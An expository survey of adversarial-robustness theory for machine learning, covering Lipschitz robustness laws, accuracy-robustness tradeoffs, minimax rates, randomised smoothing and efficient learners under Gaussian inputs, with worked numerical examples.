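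The gap shows that the robust training loss is a misleading estimate of the robust test loss, but not that f is a bad predictor, since even g has a robust test loss of at least σ².

More and colleagues then turn the gap into a lower bound on L. Over all L-Lipschitz functions, the order is again n^(1/d). For functions whose robust loss has a mean square of at most r, they obtain

L ≥ Δ / ( 2ρ√(σ² − ε) + C·n^(−1/d) + ρ√Δ ),

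where C depends on the dimension and diameter of the input region, and Δ is ε minus sampling terms that vanish as n grows. This bound levels off at order 1/ρ however large n becomes, and More and colleagues conclude that the order of L depends on ρ. But the ordinary loss never exceeds the robust loss, so the same functions also satisfy the inequality with ρ = 0, which is stronger and still grows as n^(1/d). The dependence on ρ comes from the method of proof. It does not mean that functions which fit the noise can be smoother when ρ is larger.

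### Distance to the decision boundary

For classifiers, L is meaningful only relative to the scale of the score, so a law about L does not directly limit how far inputs are from the decision boundary.

Keeping the label constant only around the training points can take few parameters. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) count the parameters that a ReLU network needs to give n arbitrary training points the right label throughout a ball around each. The number depends on the ratio of the ball's radius to half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. Up to a ratio of 1/(5n√d), order √n parameters are enough, ignoring logarithms, and fitting the labels alone already takes that many. But for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, that limit is about one ten-millionth. At a ratio of 1/2, the lower and upper bounds for the same points are about 150,000 and 2.3 billion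 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. These networks do not contradict the law, because they may be very steep between the balls.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, look at new inputs as well. Their measure, class stability, is the average distance S from a random input to the nearest point with a different label. A small S implies a large boundary volume: by Markov's inequality, at least a fraction 1 − S/ρ of inputs lie within ρ of a change of label. With S = 0.03 and ρ = 0.1, that is 70%.

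Their main theorem covers a finite family of classifiers on isoperimetric inputs, and the logarithm of the family's size, which must be at least n, plays the role of p. The input region must be bounded and connected, and each classifier's positive region closed. Let R* ≥ ε be the lowest classification error in the family. If n is large enough for the chosen ε, then with high probability every classifier with training error at most R* − ε has S below the larger of two terms, of order

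(1/ε)·√(p/(nd)) and √(log(1/ε)/d).

With p ≈ n, S is therefore at most of order 1/√d, and a constant S requires p of order nd.

On a single isoperimetric distribution, however, isoperimetry alone limits S for most useful classifiers. The signed distance to the boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so it stays within order 1/√d of its mean. If each label covers a substantial share of the inputs, the signed distance takes both signs, so its mean and S are also of order 1/√d, whatever p is. For example, a plane through the centre of the sphere in 784 dimensions has S of about 0.03. The number of parameters matters only for classifiers that give almost every input the same label, such as one that outputs +1 except in small regions around the training points labelled −1. The result is more relevant to mixtures with a separate cluster for each class, to which von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends.

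For infinite families, they replace S with the average certified radius, which is the average of |f(x)|/L, where f is the score. This average never exceeds S, and it satisfies a similar bound, with an extra logarithm, if the parameters are bounded as in the original law.

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They aimed for at least 99% training accuracy and left out the narrowest eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which did not reach it. As the networks became wider, S rose and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. The size of the weights did not track accuracy in this way. S also rose with width in networks built from step functions, whose scores have no finite Lipschitz constant. To estimate S, the researchers attacked each input with increasing strength until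 its predicted label changed. An attack can miss a closer boundary, so the measured distances may be too large.

These results agree with the direction of the law but do not test the figure of nd. The theorem gives only an upper limit on stability, and trained networks may not come near it. The fully connected networks also had a test accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10, so their stability may have levelled off far from that of the best possible classifier. In an experiment on synthetic Gaussian data, increasing the variance, which weakens concentration, made S grow less with width.

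## Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Training against an adversary usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained networks against an attack that could change every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to ρ. An ordinarily trained network classified 92.2% of the unaltered test images correctly.

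| ρ | Accuracy after adversarial training | Same network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 1.0 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 0.0 |

Mixing unaltered images into the training at ρ = 8/255 recovered five points of accuracy but cost four points under attack.

The loss of accuracy could come from the data or from the learning method. A Bayes classifier gives each input its more likely label, so no classifier has a lower ordinary error. If some Bayes classifier also has the lowest robust error, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, and a better method could achieve both. Otherwise, every method has to give up some accuracy or some robustness. A Lipschitz limit cannot cause the conflict by itself, since dividing a score by its Lipschitz constant changes no prediction.

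### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues construct a distribution on which accuracy and robustness must conflict. The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. The first feature equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is Gaussian with mean μy and variance 1. Let d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, and let the adversary change every feature by up to ρ = 2μ = 0.06.

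The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 changes the mean to −0.03y and reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. The first feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1 under this distance, but a typical margin is 0.03 for the average and 1 for the first feature.

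No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. A classifier with ordinary error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ:

1. Under this attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. With or without the attack, they therefore either match the first feature or contradict it.
2. Let u be the probability that the classifier answers against the first feature when the weak ones match it. Let v be the probability that it answers with the first feature when the weak ones contradict it.
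3. Without an attack, the weak features always point to the true label and contradict the first feature 5% of the time. The ordinary error is therefore δ = 0.95u + 0.05v.
4. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label and contradict the first feature 95% of the time. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95v + 0.05u.
5. Substituting v = (δ − 0.95u)/0.05 gives 19δ − 18u, which is at most 19δ.

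A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. The proof treats the distribution as known, so more data would not raise these limits. When the first feature disagrees with the weak ones, a classifier has to follow the weak ones to be accurate and the first to be robust.

### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the robust error as an exact sum:

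R_ρ(f) = R(f) + P[ f(x) = y, and some z within ρ of x has f(z) ≠ f(x) ].

The second term, the boundary error, is the part of the boundary volume where f is correct. In the earlier example with a threshold at 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and 5% of labels flipped, the two terms sum to 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.24.

Their example of a conflict divides [0, 1] into stripes of width ρ with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier has ordinary error 0, but every input lies within ρ of another stripe, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts +1 has ordinary and robust error 1/2. No classifier has a lower robust error, because the adversary can move x and x + ρ, which have opposite labels, to their midpoint.

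This sum led to a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

φ(y·f(x)) + max over z within ρ of x of φ(f(x)·f(z)/λ).

Here φ is a continuous substitute for classification error, such as the hinge loss. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second, which does not involve the label, penalises a score that changes sign near x. In the striped example, a large λ gives the Bayes classifier and a small λ gives the constant one. TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most 47%.

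The sum holds for every classifier and every distribution, so it does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. The stripes example does prove that a conflict exists, but the width of the stripes was chosen to match the adversary's radius.

### Unequal classes

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) find a conflict between accuracy and robustness in a common statistical setting. Two Gaussian classes have means μ and −μ and the same spread in every direction, and the adversary can move each input a Euclidean distance of at most ρ.

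On a line with variance 1, the best classifier answers +1 above some threshold. The attack moves both classes towards the threshold by ρ, so the robust error equals the ordinary error for means μ − ρ and −(μ − ρ). *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the corresponding formula for linear classifiers in any dimension. If a share π of the examples is positive, the best thresholds are

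−ln(π/(1 − π)) / (2μ) for ordinary error and −ln(π/(1 − π)) / (2(μ − ρ)) for robust error.

When the classes are equally common, both thresholds are 0 and there is no conflict. For π = 0.9, μ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the thresholds differ:

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 (lowest ordinary error) | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| −2.20 (lowest robust error) | 8.9% | 9.9% |

The attack makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the more common label becomes the better guess over a wider range of inputs. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier minimises both standard and robust error when the classes are not equally common.

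A third class can make the change abrupt. Suppose the class means are −1, 0 and 1, and the classes make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the population. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −0.35 and 0.35 to the middle class. Its ordinary accuracy is 60.2%, and its robust accuracy at ρ = 0.2 is 50.7%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has lower ordinary accuracy, 58.9%, but higher robust accuracy, 55.2%. Dobriban and colleagues show that a small change in the parameters can make the best robust classifier jump from one form to the other.

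Accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the labels are equally likely, as in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training on some Gaussian mixtures reduces ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

The loss of accuracy can be tiny, however. If ρ is 0.01 instead of 0.5 in the two-class example, the best threshold moves by only 0.011, and the ordinary error rises by about five in a million. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a general bound on how far the boundary moves when ρ is small. They allow any classifier and assume that the difference between the two class densities changes at a positive rate across the Bayes boundary. The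 boundary of the best robust classifier then lies within order ρ of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within order √ρ if it has corners.

Restricting the class of classifiers can make the conflict much worse. Morris and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who found a problem on which no linear classifier has both low ordinary risk and low robust risk. Nakkiran argues that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so a richer class would remove the conflict with accuracy.

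### Separated classes

In all these examples the classes overlap or touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* starts from the opposite assumption, that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of possible positive and negative inputs, and define

f(x) = ( dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊) ) / (2r),

where dist(x, X₊) is the distance from x to the nearest point of X₊. The sign of f is always correct and withstands every move shorter than r:

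1. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t. The difference changes by at most 2t, so f has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r.
2. At a positive input, dist(x, X₊) = 0 and dist(x, X₋) ≥ 2r, so f(x) ≥ 1. At a negative input, f(x) ≤ −1 for the same reason.
3. The certified radius |f(x)|/L is therefore at least r at every input.

With more than two classes, the classifier picks the class whose set is nearest to the input, and it is robust for the same reason as the nearest-example classifier described earlier.

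To see whether real data satisfy the assumption, the researchers measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel value. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet of photographs in a few broad classes. The last column shows half the smallest training distance divided by the usual attack radius. The theorem requires this ratio to be greater than 1.

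| Dataset | Usual ρ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that current training methods cause the conflict and that it is not intrinsic to these tasks. Their experiments support this view. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on test images, so much of its robustness came from memorising the training images and did not carry over to new ones.

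Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced this gap. On SVHN, it raised the ordinary accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher ordinary accuracy, at 96.7%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

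### What the measured distances can show

The separation theorem is correct, but the measurements are weak evidence that its assumption holds because they use only one notion of distance. Two images that differ by 0.212 in some pixel are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance. This guarantees protection only against Euclidean moves shorter than 0.106, but Tsipras and colleagues used Euclidean attacks of size 0.314 on CIFAR-10. The true Euclidean separation may be much larger, but neither distance covers rotations or other changes that leave an image recognisable.

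SVHN also contained one image twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet had three such pairs. The smallest distances in the table exclude these duplicates and a few very noisy images.

Random label noise does not by itself create a conflict. Suppose the true classes are 2r apart and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. The function f above then has an error of 5% with or without an attack, and no classifier can do better. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if the more likely label changes within the adversary's reach.

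Finite samples are a more serious problem, because they can look well separated even when the classes overlap. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples from the distribution with 10,000 weak features. Any two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, because there are so many features. The measured separation would be about 70 times ρ = 0.06, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict on this distribution. For any fixed training and test set, we could write down a perfectly robust classifier, but only by using the test labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its measurements do not prove anything about the underlying distribution.

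The ratio r/ρ also does not predict how much robust training reduces accuracy. The ratio is similar for MNIST (3.7) and CIFAR-10 (3.4), yet at these radii Tsipras and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on MNIST and a loss of 12.6 points on CIFAR-10.

They also varied the number of training examples. Adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. If the loss of accuracy came only from a shortage of data, we would expect it to shrink as the sample grew. But robust learning may need far more data than these datasets contain, so the trend does not rule out that explanation.

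### Excess risk and boundary volume

In November 2026, Zhang, Peng and Yang measured the conflict for distributions whose classes need not be separated. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label +1, and let R* be the error of the Bayes classifier, which answers +1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2. The ordinary excess risk of f is R(f) − R*, and its adversarial excess risk is R_ρ(f) − R*. Writing B_ρ(f) for the boundary volume, they prove that

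½·( R(f) − R* + B_ρ(f) ) ≤ R_ρ(f) − R* ≤ R(f) − R* + B_ρ(f).

The proof treats each input x separately. Let Δ = |η(x) − 1/2|, so the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − Δ.

1. If f is constant within distance ρ of x, the adversary can do nothing. Both excess risks at x are 2Δ if f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, and 0 otherwise. The contribution to the boundary volume is 0, so both inequalities hold.
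2. If f takes both labels within distance ρ, the adversary can always cause an error. The adversarial excess at x is 1 − (1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + Δ.
3. In that case x contributes 1 to the boundary volume and either 0 or 2Δ to the ordinary excess. Their sum is between 1 and 1 + 2Δ, so 1/2 + Δ is at least half the sum and at most the whole sum.
4. Averaging over x proves the result.

Because the boundary volume, unlike the boundary error in TRADES, ignores the labels, a classifier's vulnerability beyond its ordinary excess risk is a matter of geometry. (For Gaussian inputs, Lange and colleagues have an algorithm that achieves both near-optimal accuracy within a class of robust functions and small boundary volume.)

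### Erasing a region or keeping its boundary

Suppose that η is slightly above 1/2 on most of an interval but dips below it on a region of width h. A classifier has two options:

- It can erase the region by giving the whole interval one label. If the dip has depth about h^β, this adds about h^β·h = h^(β+1) to the ordinary excess risk.
- It can keep the region and change label at its edges. Inputs within ρ of an edge are then vulnerable, which adds about ρ to the boundary volume.

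Up to constants, the region adds at least the smaller of h^(β+1) and ρ to the total. The two are equal when h = ρ^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ρ = 0.0001, a classifier that minimises the total should erase regions narrower than about 0.01 and keep wider ones.

The exponent β describes how smooth η is. For β ≤ 1, |η(x) − η(z)| must be at most a constant times d(x, z)^β, so β = 1 means that η is Lipschitz. For β > 1, η must have bounded derivatives. A β-smooth function can have dips of width h and depth about h^β, and when β ≤ 1 dips of that width can't be deeper.

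A second exponent, α, limits the total width of such regions. The probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^α, so a small α allows many inputs whose labels are nearly a coin toss. If M regions of width h have depth h^β, their total probability Mh can be at most about h^(αβ). This allows M to be about h^(αβ−1), which is large when αβ < 1. At the break-even width, each region costs about ρ, and the total is

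ρ·h^(αβ−1) = ρ^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

### Minimax rates

Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that, up to constants, the lowest adversarial excess risk that a learner can guarantee from n examples in d dimensions is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + A(ρ).

The first term is the known rate for ordinary classification. The second, A(ρ), is the cost of the attack:

| Exponents | A(ρ) |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | ρ^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | ρ·log(e/ρ) |
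| αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1, or αβ > 1 | ρ |

The logarithm appears because η can cross 1/2 at about log(1/ρ) different scales, each of which contributes about ρ. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a density on the unit cube that is bounded above and away from zero, that αβ ≤ d, and that α·min(β, 1) ≤ 1.

For α = 1/2, β = 1, d = 2 and a million examples, the first term is 0.0056. The attack term is also 0.0056 at ρ = 0.001 and rises to 0.032 at ρ = 0.01. More data reduces only the first term. In the worst case, A(ρ) remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly.

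If smoothness differs between directions, the first term depends on the harmonic mean of the exponents, and the attack term depends on the smallest one. Extra smoothness in the other directions can therefore help a learner when data is scarce, but it does not improve the order of the attack term.

The classifier that achieves these rates fits a polynomial in each cell of the cube, like the earlier regression estimator, and predicts +1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. Under a strong attack, the cells should be about as wide as the break-even width from before, ρ^(1/(β+1)), so that the fit smooths away regions not worth keeping. For β = 1 and ρ = 0.01, this width is 0.1, about ten times the width needed in regression, where no label can flip.

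A learner that does not know β can choose the cell width that gives the lowest robust error on held-out data. Zhang, Peng and Yang tested this version on 569 breast cancer cases, using three features computed from images of cell nuclei. Its average error over attack radii from 0 to 0.08 was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network and 7.0% for TRADES.

### A budget for ordinary accuracy

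The attack term alone does not show a conflict, because the same classifier might achieve the best rate for both risks. To test this, Zhang, Peng and Yang limit the ordinary excess risk to a budget ε and ask how low the adversarial excess risk can then be. Their result covers β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, with a budget of at least the ordinary minimax order. The attack term becomes

- ρ^(αβ) if ε ≤ ρ^(β(1+α));
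- ρ·ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) for larger ε up to ρ^(β(1+α)/(β+1));
- ρ^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the unrestricted rate, for any larger ε.

The middle formula follows from the choice between erasing regions and keeping them. Erasing all M regions of width h reduces accuracy by M·h^(β+1), or about h^(β(1+α)), so if the allowed loss is ε, the classifier can erase them all only up to h = ε^(1/(β(1+α))). If the regions are slightly wider than this, it must keep most of them, and each one it keeps reduces robustness by about ρ. If the allowed loss is even smaller, it must keep regions narrower than ρ. The vulnerable strips then overlap, so the loss of robustness stops growing at ρ^(αβ).

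For α = 1/2, β = 1, ρ = 0.0001 and unlimited data, the curve looks as follows, ignoring constants:

| Budget for ordinary excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 or less | 0.01 |
| 0.000008 | 0.005 |
| 0.000125 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 or more | 0.001 |

A classifier with nearly perfect ordinary accuracy can therefore have ten times the adversarial excess risk of one whose ordinary accuracy is a tenth of a percentage point lower.

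With limited data, the smallest feasible budget is of order n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). If every direction is equally smooth, a classifier with the best ordinary rate cannot also have the best robust rate when ρ shrinks with n but remains much larger than n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). For d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and ρ = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk has order n^(−3/8), but a classifier with the best ordinary rate can guarantee only n^(−1/3). Both tend to zero, and their ratio grows slowly, as n^(1/24), which is 1.8 for a million examples. These rates are for the worst distribution in the class, in which η crosses 1/2 many times at a scale matched to ρ.

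Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, find a similar threshold for linear functions under squared loss, which they call the "free lunch" threshold. It is the tolerance at which the best robust risk can be achieved up to a constant factor. Suppose y = 3x plus Gaussian noise, where both x and the noise have variance 1. At ρ = 0.1, the slope with the lowest robust risk is about 2.91. Using 2.91 instead of 3 raises the ordinary risk by 0.8% and lowers the robust risk by 0.6%.

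### Separated classes or a crossing

The separation theorem and the minimax rates rest on different assumptions about where η crosses 1/2. If the classes are more than 2ρ apart, η can cross 1/2 in the empty space between them, out of the adversary's reach. Some Bayes classifier then has boundary volume 0, and by the inequality above its adversarial excess risk is also 0, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this case.

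The minimax theorem assumes that inputs occur throughout the cube and that η is continuous. If each label is more likely somewhere in the cube, then η must cross 1/2 among the data, and the Bayes classifier has positive boundary volume for every ρ > 0. Accuracy and robustness can then conflict, but they need not. For two equally common Gaussian classes, η crosses 1/2 halfway between the means, and the Bayes classifier is still the most robust. A conflict arises when moving or removing part of the boundary prevents more successful attacks than it adds ordinary errors, as happens with unequal classes.

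## Efficient algorithms in high dimension

Even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict, a learner still has to find a function that is both accurate and robust. The metric-space algorithms described earlier take time exponential in the doubling dimension. For inputs with hundreds of coordinates, a usable algorithm must run in time polynomial in the number of coordinates d for fixed target accuracy ε.

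No algorithm can achieve this for every distribution, because the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with d. The earlier grid with coin-toss labels shows this growth for Lipschitz functions, and Lange and colleagues note it for robust classifiers. Most of the results below therefore assume standard Gaussian inputs, whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Under this distribution, a 1-Lipschitz function has variance at most 1, however large d is.

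Average accuracy is easier to achieve, but a predictor that is accurate on average can still have a narrow spike, like the one in the earlier example. One could repair such a predictor by correcting its values on a net (a set of points so dense that every input lies close to one of them) and then applying McShane's extension. However, the running time and the length of the result's description are then exponential in d. With only two points per axis, a net in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ points.

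### Polynomial regression

Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio introduced the usual method for agnostic learning under Gaussian inputs. With labels 0 and 1, it has two steps:

1. Among polynomials of degree at most k, find the p with the lowest average |p(x) − y| on the sample. This is a linear program.
2. Choose a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and predict 1 wherever p(x) ≥ θ.

If y = 1 and p(x) = 0.7, only thresholds above 0.7 give the wrong answer. They make up 30% of all thresholds, which equals |p(x) − y|. The classification error, averaged over random thresholds, is therefore at most the average absolute loss of p. If some polynomial of degree k is within ε of the best classifier on average, the method's error is about opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error in the class.

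Polynomial regression takes a lot of computation in high dimension because the number of coefficients grows roughly as dᵏ, where d is the dimension and k is the degree. For d = 100, a polynomial has 5,151 coefficients at degree 2 and 4.6 million at degree 4. Halfspaces, which divide the space along a flat boundary, require a degree of order 1/ε². In *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) called this method the only known technique for the problem.

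Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio showed that a low-degree polynomial is enough when the classifier's boundary has a small surface area. This surface area is half the limit of boundary volume divided by ρ as ρ shrinks to zero. Robust classifiers are therefore easy to learn, but the learned polynomial may not be robust.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give the example of a classifier that returns the sign of the product of the first 100 coordinates, a polynomial of degree 100. Changing the sign of any one of these coordinates flips the label, so an adversary with ρ = 0.01 can change the label whenever at least one of them lies within 0.01 of zero. This happens for 55% of inputs, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace through the centre. Polynomial regression might never return this product, but its accuracy guarantee does not rule out similar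 functions.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing removes small fragile spots by a vote. Given any classifier f with values 0 and 1 and a noise level σ, let g(x) be the probability that f(x + σz) = 1, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier returns 1 when g(x) is at least 1/2. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then the score

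s(x) = σ·Φ⁻¹(g(x))

is 1-Lipschitz, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose g(x) = p. The noise around x then lands in the region where f = 1 with probability p.
2. If x moves a distance t, this probability falls most when the region is a halfspace and x moves straight towards or past its boundary.
3. A halfspace with probability p has its boundary at a signed distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The move reduces this distance by t, so s falls by at most t. The same argument limits how much s can rise.

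The certified radius is therefore |s(x)|. If 90% of the noisy copies receive label 1 and σ = 0.5, the label of x cannot change within a distance of 0.64. The *unit step* is the function on the line that is 0 below zero and 1 from zero onwards. Its vote share is Φ(x/σ), so s(x) = x, the exact signed distance to the boundary.

The argument works for any f, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the correct label is 1 only in a band of width w between two parallel planes. The vote share for label 1 is highest at the centre of the band, where it is 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1. This is less than 1/2 when w < 1.35σ, so with σ = 0.1 and a band of width 0.05, the smoothed classifier never outputs label 1. If the band runs through the centre of the distribution, it contains 2% of the inputs, and the smoothed classifier gets all of them wrong.

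Halfspaces do not have this problem, since at least half of the noisy copies of any input keep its label. Lange and Vasilyan build their algorithm on this fact. It applies to inputs that are centred and scaled like a Gaussian, with thin tails and a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is a concave function. There are three steps:

1. Run polynomial regression with two extra convex constraints. Random noise must change the output little on average, and few inputs may be isolated, meaning that most of their noisy copies have a different label.
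2. Round the polynomial with a combination of four thresholds.
3. At each new input, estimate how many noisy copies have a different label, and flip the label if the share is too high.

The resulting classifier has error opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(ρ + ε). The algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors, which is the same as polynomial regression without robustness. But if the noise is wide compared with the band in the earlier example, every input in the band is isolated, so step 3 flips them all and leaves a constant classifier.

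Lange and Vasilyan show that the same algorithm lets users check the robustness of a classifier trained by someone they do not trust. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that such a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor and then control the classifier's output through tiny changes to the input. Assuming that randomised algorithms can be made deterministic with at most a polynomial slowdown (P = BPP), users can run a deterministic test that never accepts an input whose label can change within distance ρ. If the trainer used the algorithm as described, the test rejects only a fraction O(ρ + ε) of inputs.

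### Learning a Lipschitz function

In November 2026, Lange and colleagues published *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, which gives a proper learner for all Lipschitz functions under Gaussian inputs. They know of no earlier such learner that runs in less than exponential time in d. Dividing the labels by L reduces the problem to the case L = 1.

The learner starts with polynomial regression but limits the gradient defect of p,

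Γ(p) = E[ max(0, ‖∇p(x)‖ − 1)² ],

which measures how far the slope exceeds 1 on average. The gradient depends linearly on the coefficients, so Γ is a convex function of them and the whole problem remains convex. The learner can estimate Γ from the sample inputs.

A good solution can be built from the best 1-Lipschitz function g. Averaging g over slight Gaussian noise keeps it 1-Lipschitz, and the result can then be expanded in polynomials and cut off above degree k. If the noise has variance of about 2t, the averaging changes g by at most √t in root mean square, and the cutoff changes it by at most e^(−tk). The defect is at most e^(−2tk). Because this bound falls exponentially with k, the learner can require a tiny defect by raising k in proportion to log(1/defect).

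Even if its average defect is tiny, p can still be steep in places. To show that a true 1-Lipschitz function is nearby, we average p over noise once more and clip the result to [−B, B], which gives a function q.

1. At most inputs x, the averaging guarantees a slope of at most 1 throughout the ball of radius 2B around x. This follows from Harnack's inequality, which limits how much averages over two overlapping Gaussian clouds can differ.
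2. For any z in that ball, q(x) is therefore at most q(z) + ‖x − z‖. For z outside it, the same inequality holds because two values in [−B, B] differ by at most 2B.
3. Let h(x) be the minimum of q(z) + ‖x − z‖ over all z, which is McShane's formula applied to the whole space. The function h is 1-Lipschitz, and by step 2 it equals q at most inputs.

The share of exceptions is at most Γ(p) times a factor that grows exponentially with the ratio of B² to the noise variance, so the defect must be small enough to offset this factor.

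The learner cannot compute h, because the minimum runs over the whole space. It corrects q at one input at a time instead, using votes. It evaluates q at random points around x. For each number a, let v(a) be the share of these values that are at most a. Apart from a cap on the penalty, the corrected value is

min over a of ( a + c·max(0, −Φ⁻¹(v(a))) ),

where c is close to the standard deviation of the noise. A number a with at least half the votes carries no penalty, and the penalty rises as its share falls below one half. For each fixed a, the penalty comes from a smoothed score like s(x) above, so it changes by at most the distance that x moves. The minimum has the same property, which makes the corrected function 1-Lipschitz whatever q was.

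For the unit step, the share of values equal to 0 at an input x > 0 is Φ(−x/c), so a = 0 has penalty x and total x. For a = 1, every value counts as a vote, and the total is 1. The corrected function is therefore 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. The median of the nearby values would have kept the jump. If q is the narrow spike instead, a = 0 has nearly all the votes everywhere, so the spike disappears.

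If q is already 1-Lipschitz, the correction returns the median of the nearby values, which is close to q(x) on average. If q differs from the 1-Lipschitz function h only on a tiny set, few of the random points land in it, so the correction still changes q little.

Computing the vote shares exactly would require infinitely many random points, so the learner draws a finite set of offsets once, stores them and uses them for every input. With enough offsets, the result is within β of the ideal correction at all inputs at once, but it may still contain small, steep steps. Averaging over noise then flattens these steps and leaves a slope of at most 1 + 2√β on a large ball. The learner divides the function by this bound, which is 1.02 when β = 0.0001. For any input outside the ball, it uses the value at the nearest point of the ball. The final function is deterministic and exactly 1-Lipschitz.

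For general L, the loss is at most E(L) + ε with high probability. The number of examples, the running time and the size of the resulting formula are all

(d+1)^poly(VL/ε),

up to a power of log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure and V² ≥ 1 is a known bound on the variance of the labels. Without any control of their scale, rare enormous labels could dominate the loss and never appear in the sample. Since the learner satisfies the bicriteria lemma with a = b = 1, its robust risk under absolute loss is at most E_ρ(L) + Lρ + ε.

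The algorithm is far from practical. The proof bounds the error from the vote correction by 31τ if the defect is at most exp(−4/τ⁴), so a bound of 0.31 requires a defect of at most exp(−400,000,000). At t = 0.01, the construction above reaches that level with polynomials of degree 20 billion. For comparison, if the labels come from a 1-Lipschitz function, predicting their mean everywhere has an error of at most 1.

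### Learning a robust classifier

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* uses similar tools for classification. A classifier has boundary profile K if its boundary volume is at most Kρ for every ρ > 0. The unit step has K = 0.8, because its boundary volume is the probability that |x| ≤ ρ, which is at most 0.8ρ. The same value works for every halfspace. The theorem assumes K ≥ 1, but a classifier with a smaller K also satisfies the definition with K = 1. Let opt_K be the lowest classification error among all classifiers with boundary profile K.

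As before, a random threshold θ turns a polynomial p into a classifier. The classifier gives two different labels within distance ρ of x only if θ lies between the smallest and largest values of p in the ball of radius ρ around x. Averaged over thresholds, the boundary volume is therefore at most the average range of p over such balls. A polynomial with a small loss and a small average range would solve the problem, and the TRADES method of the previous section has much the same aim. But finding the range involves maximising a polynomial over a ball, which is NP-hard in the worst case.

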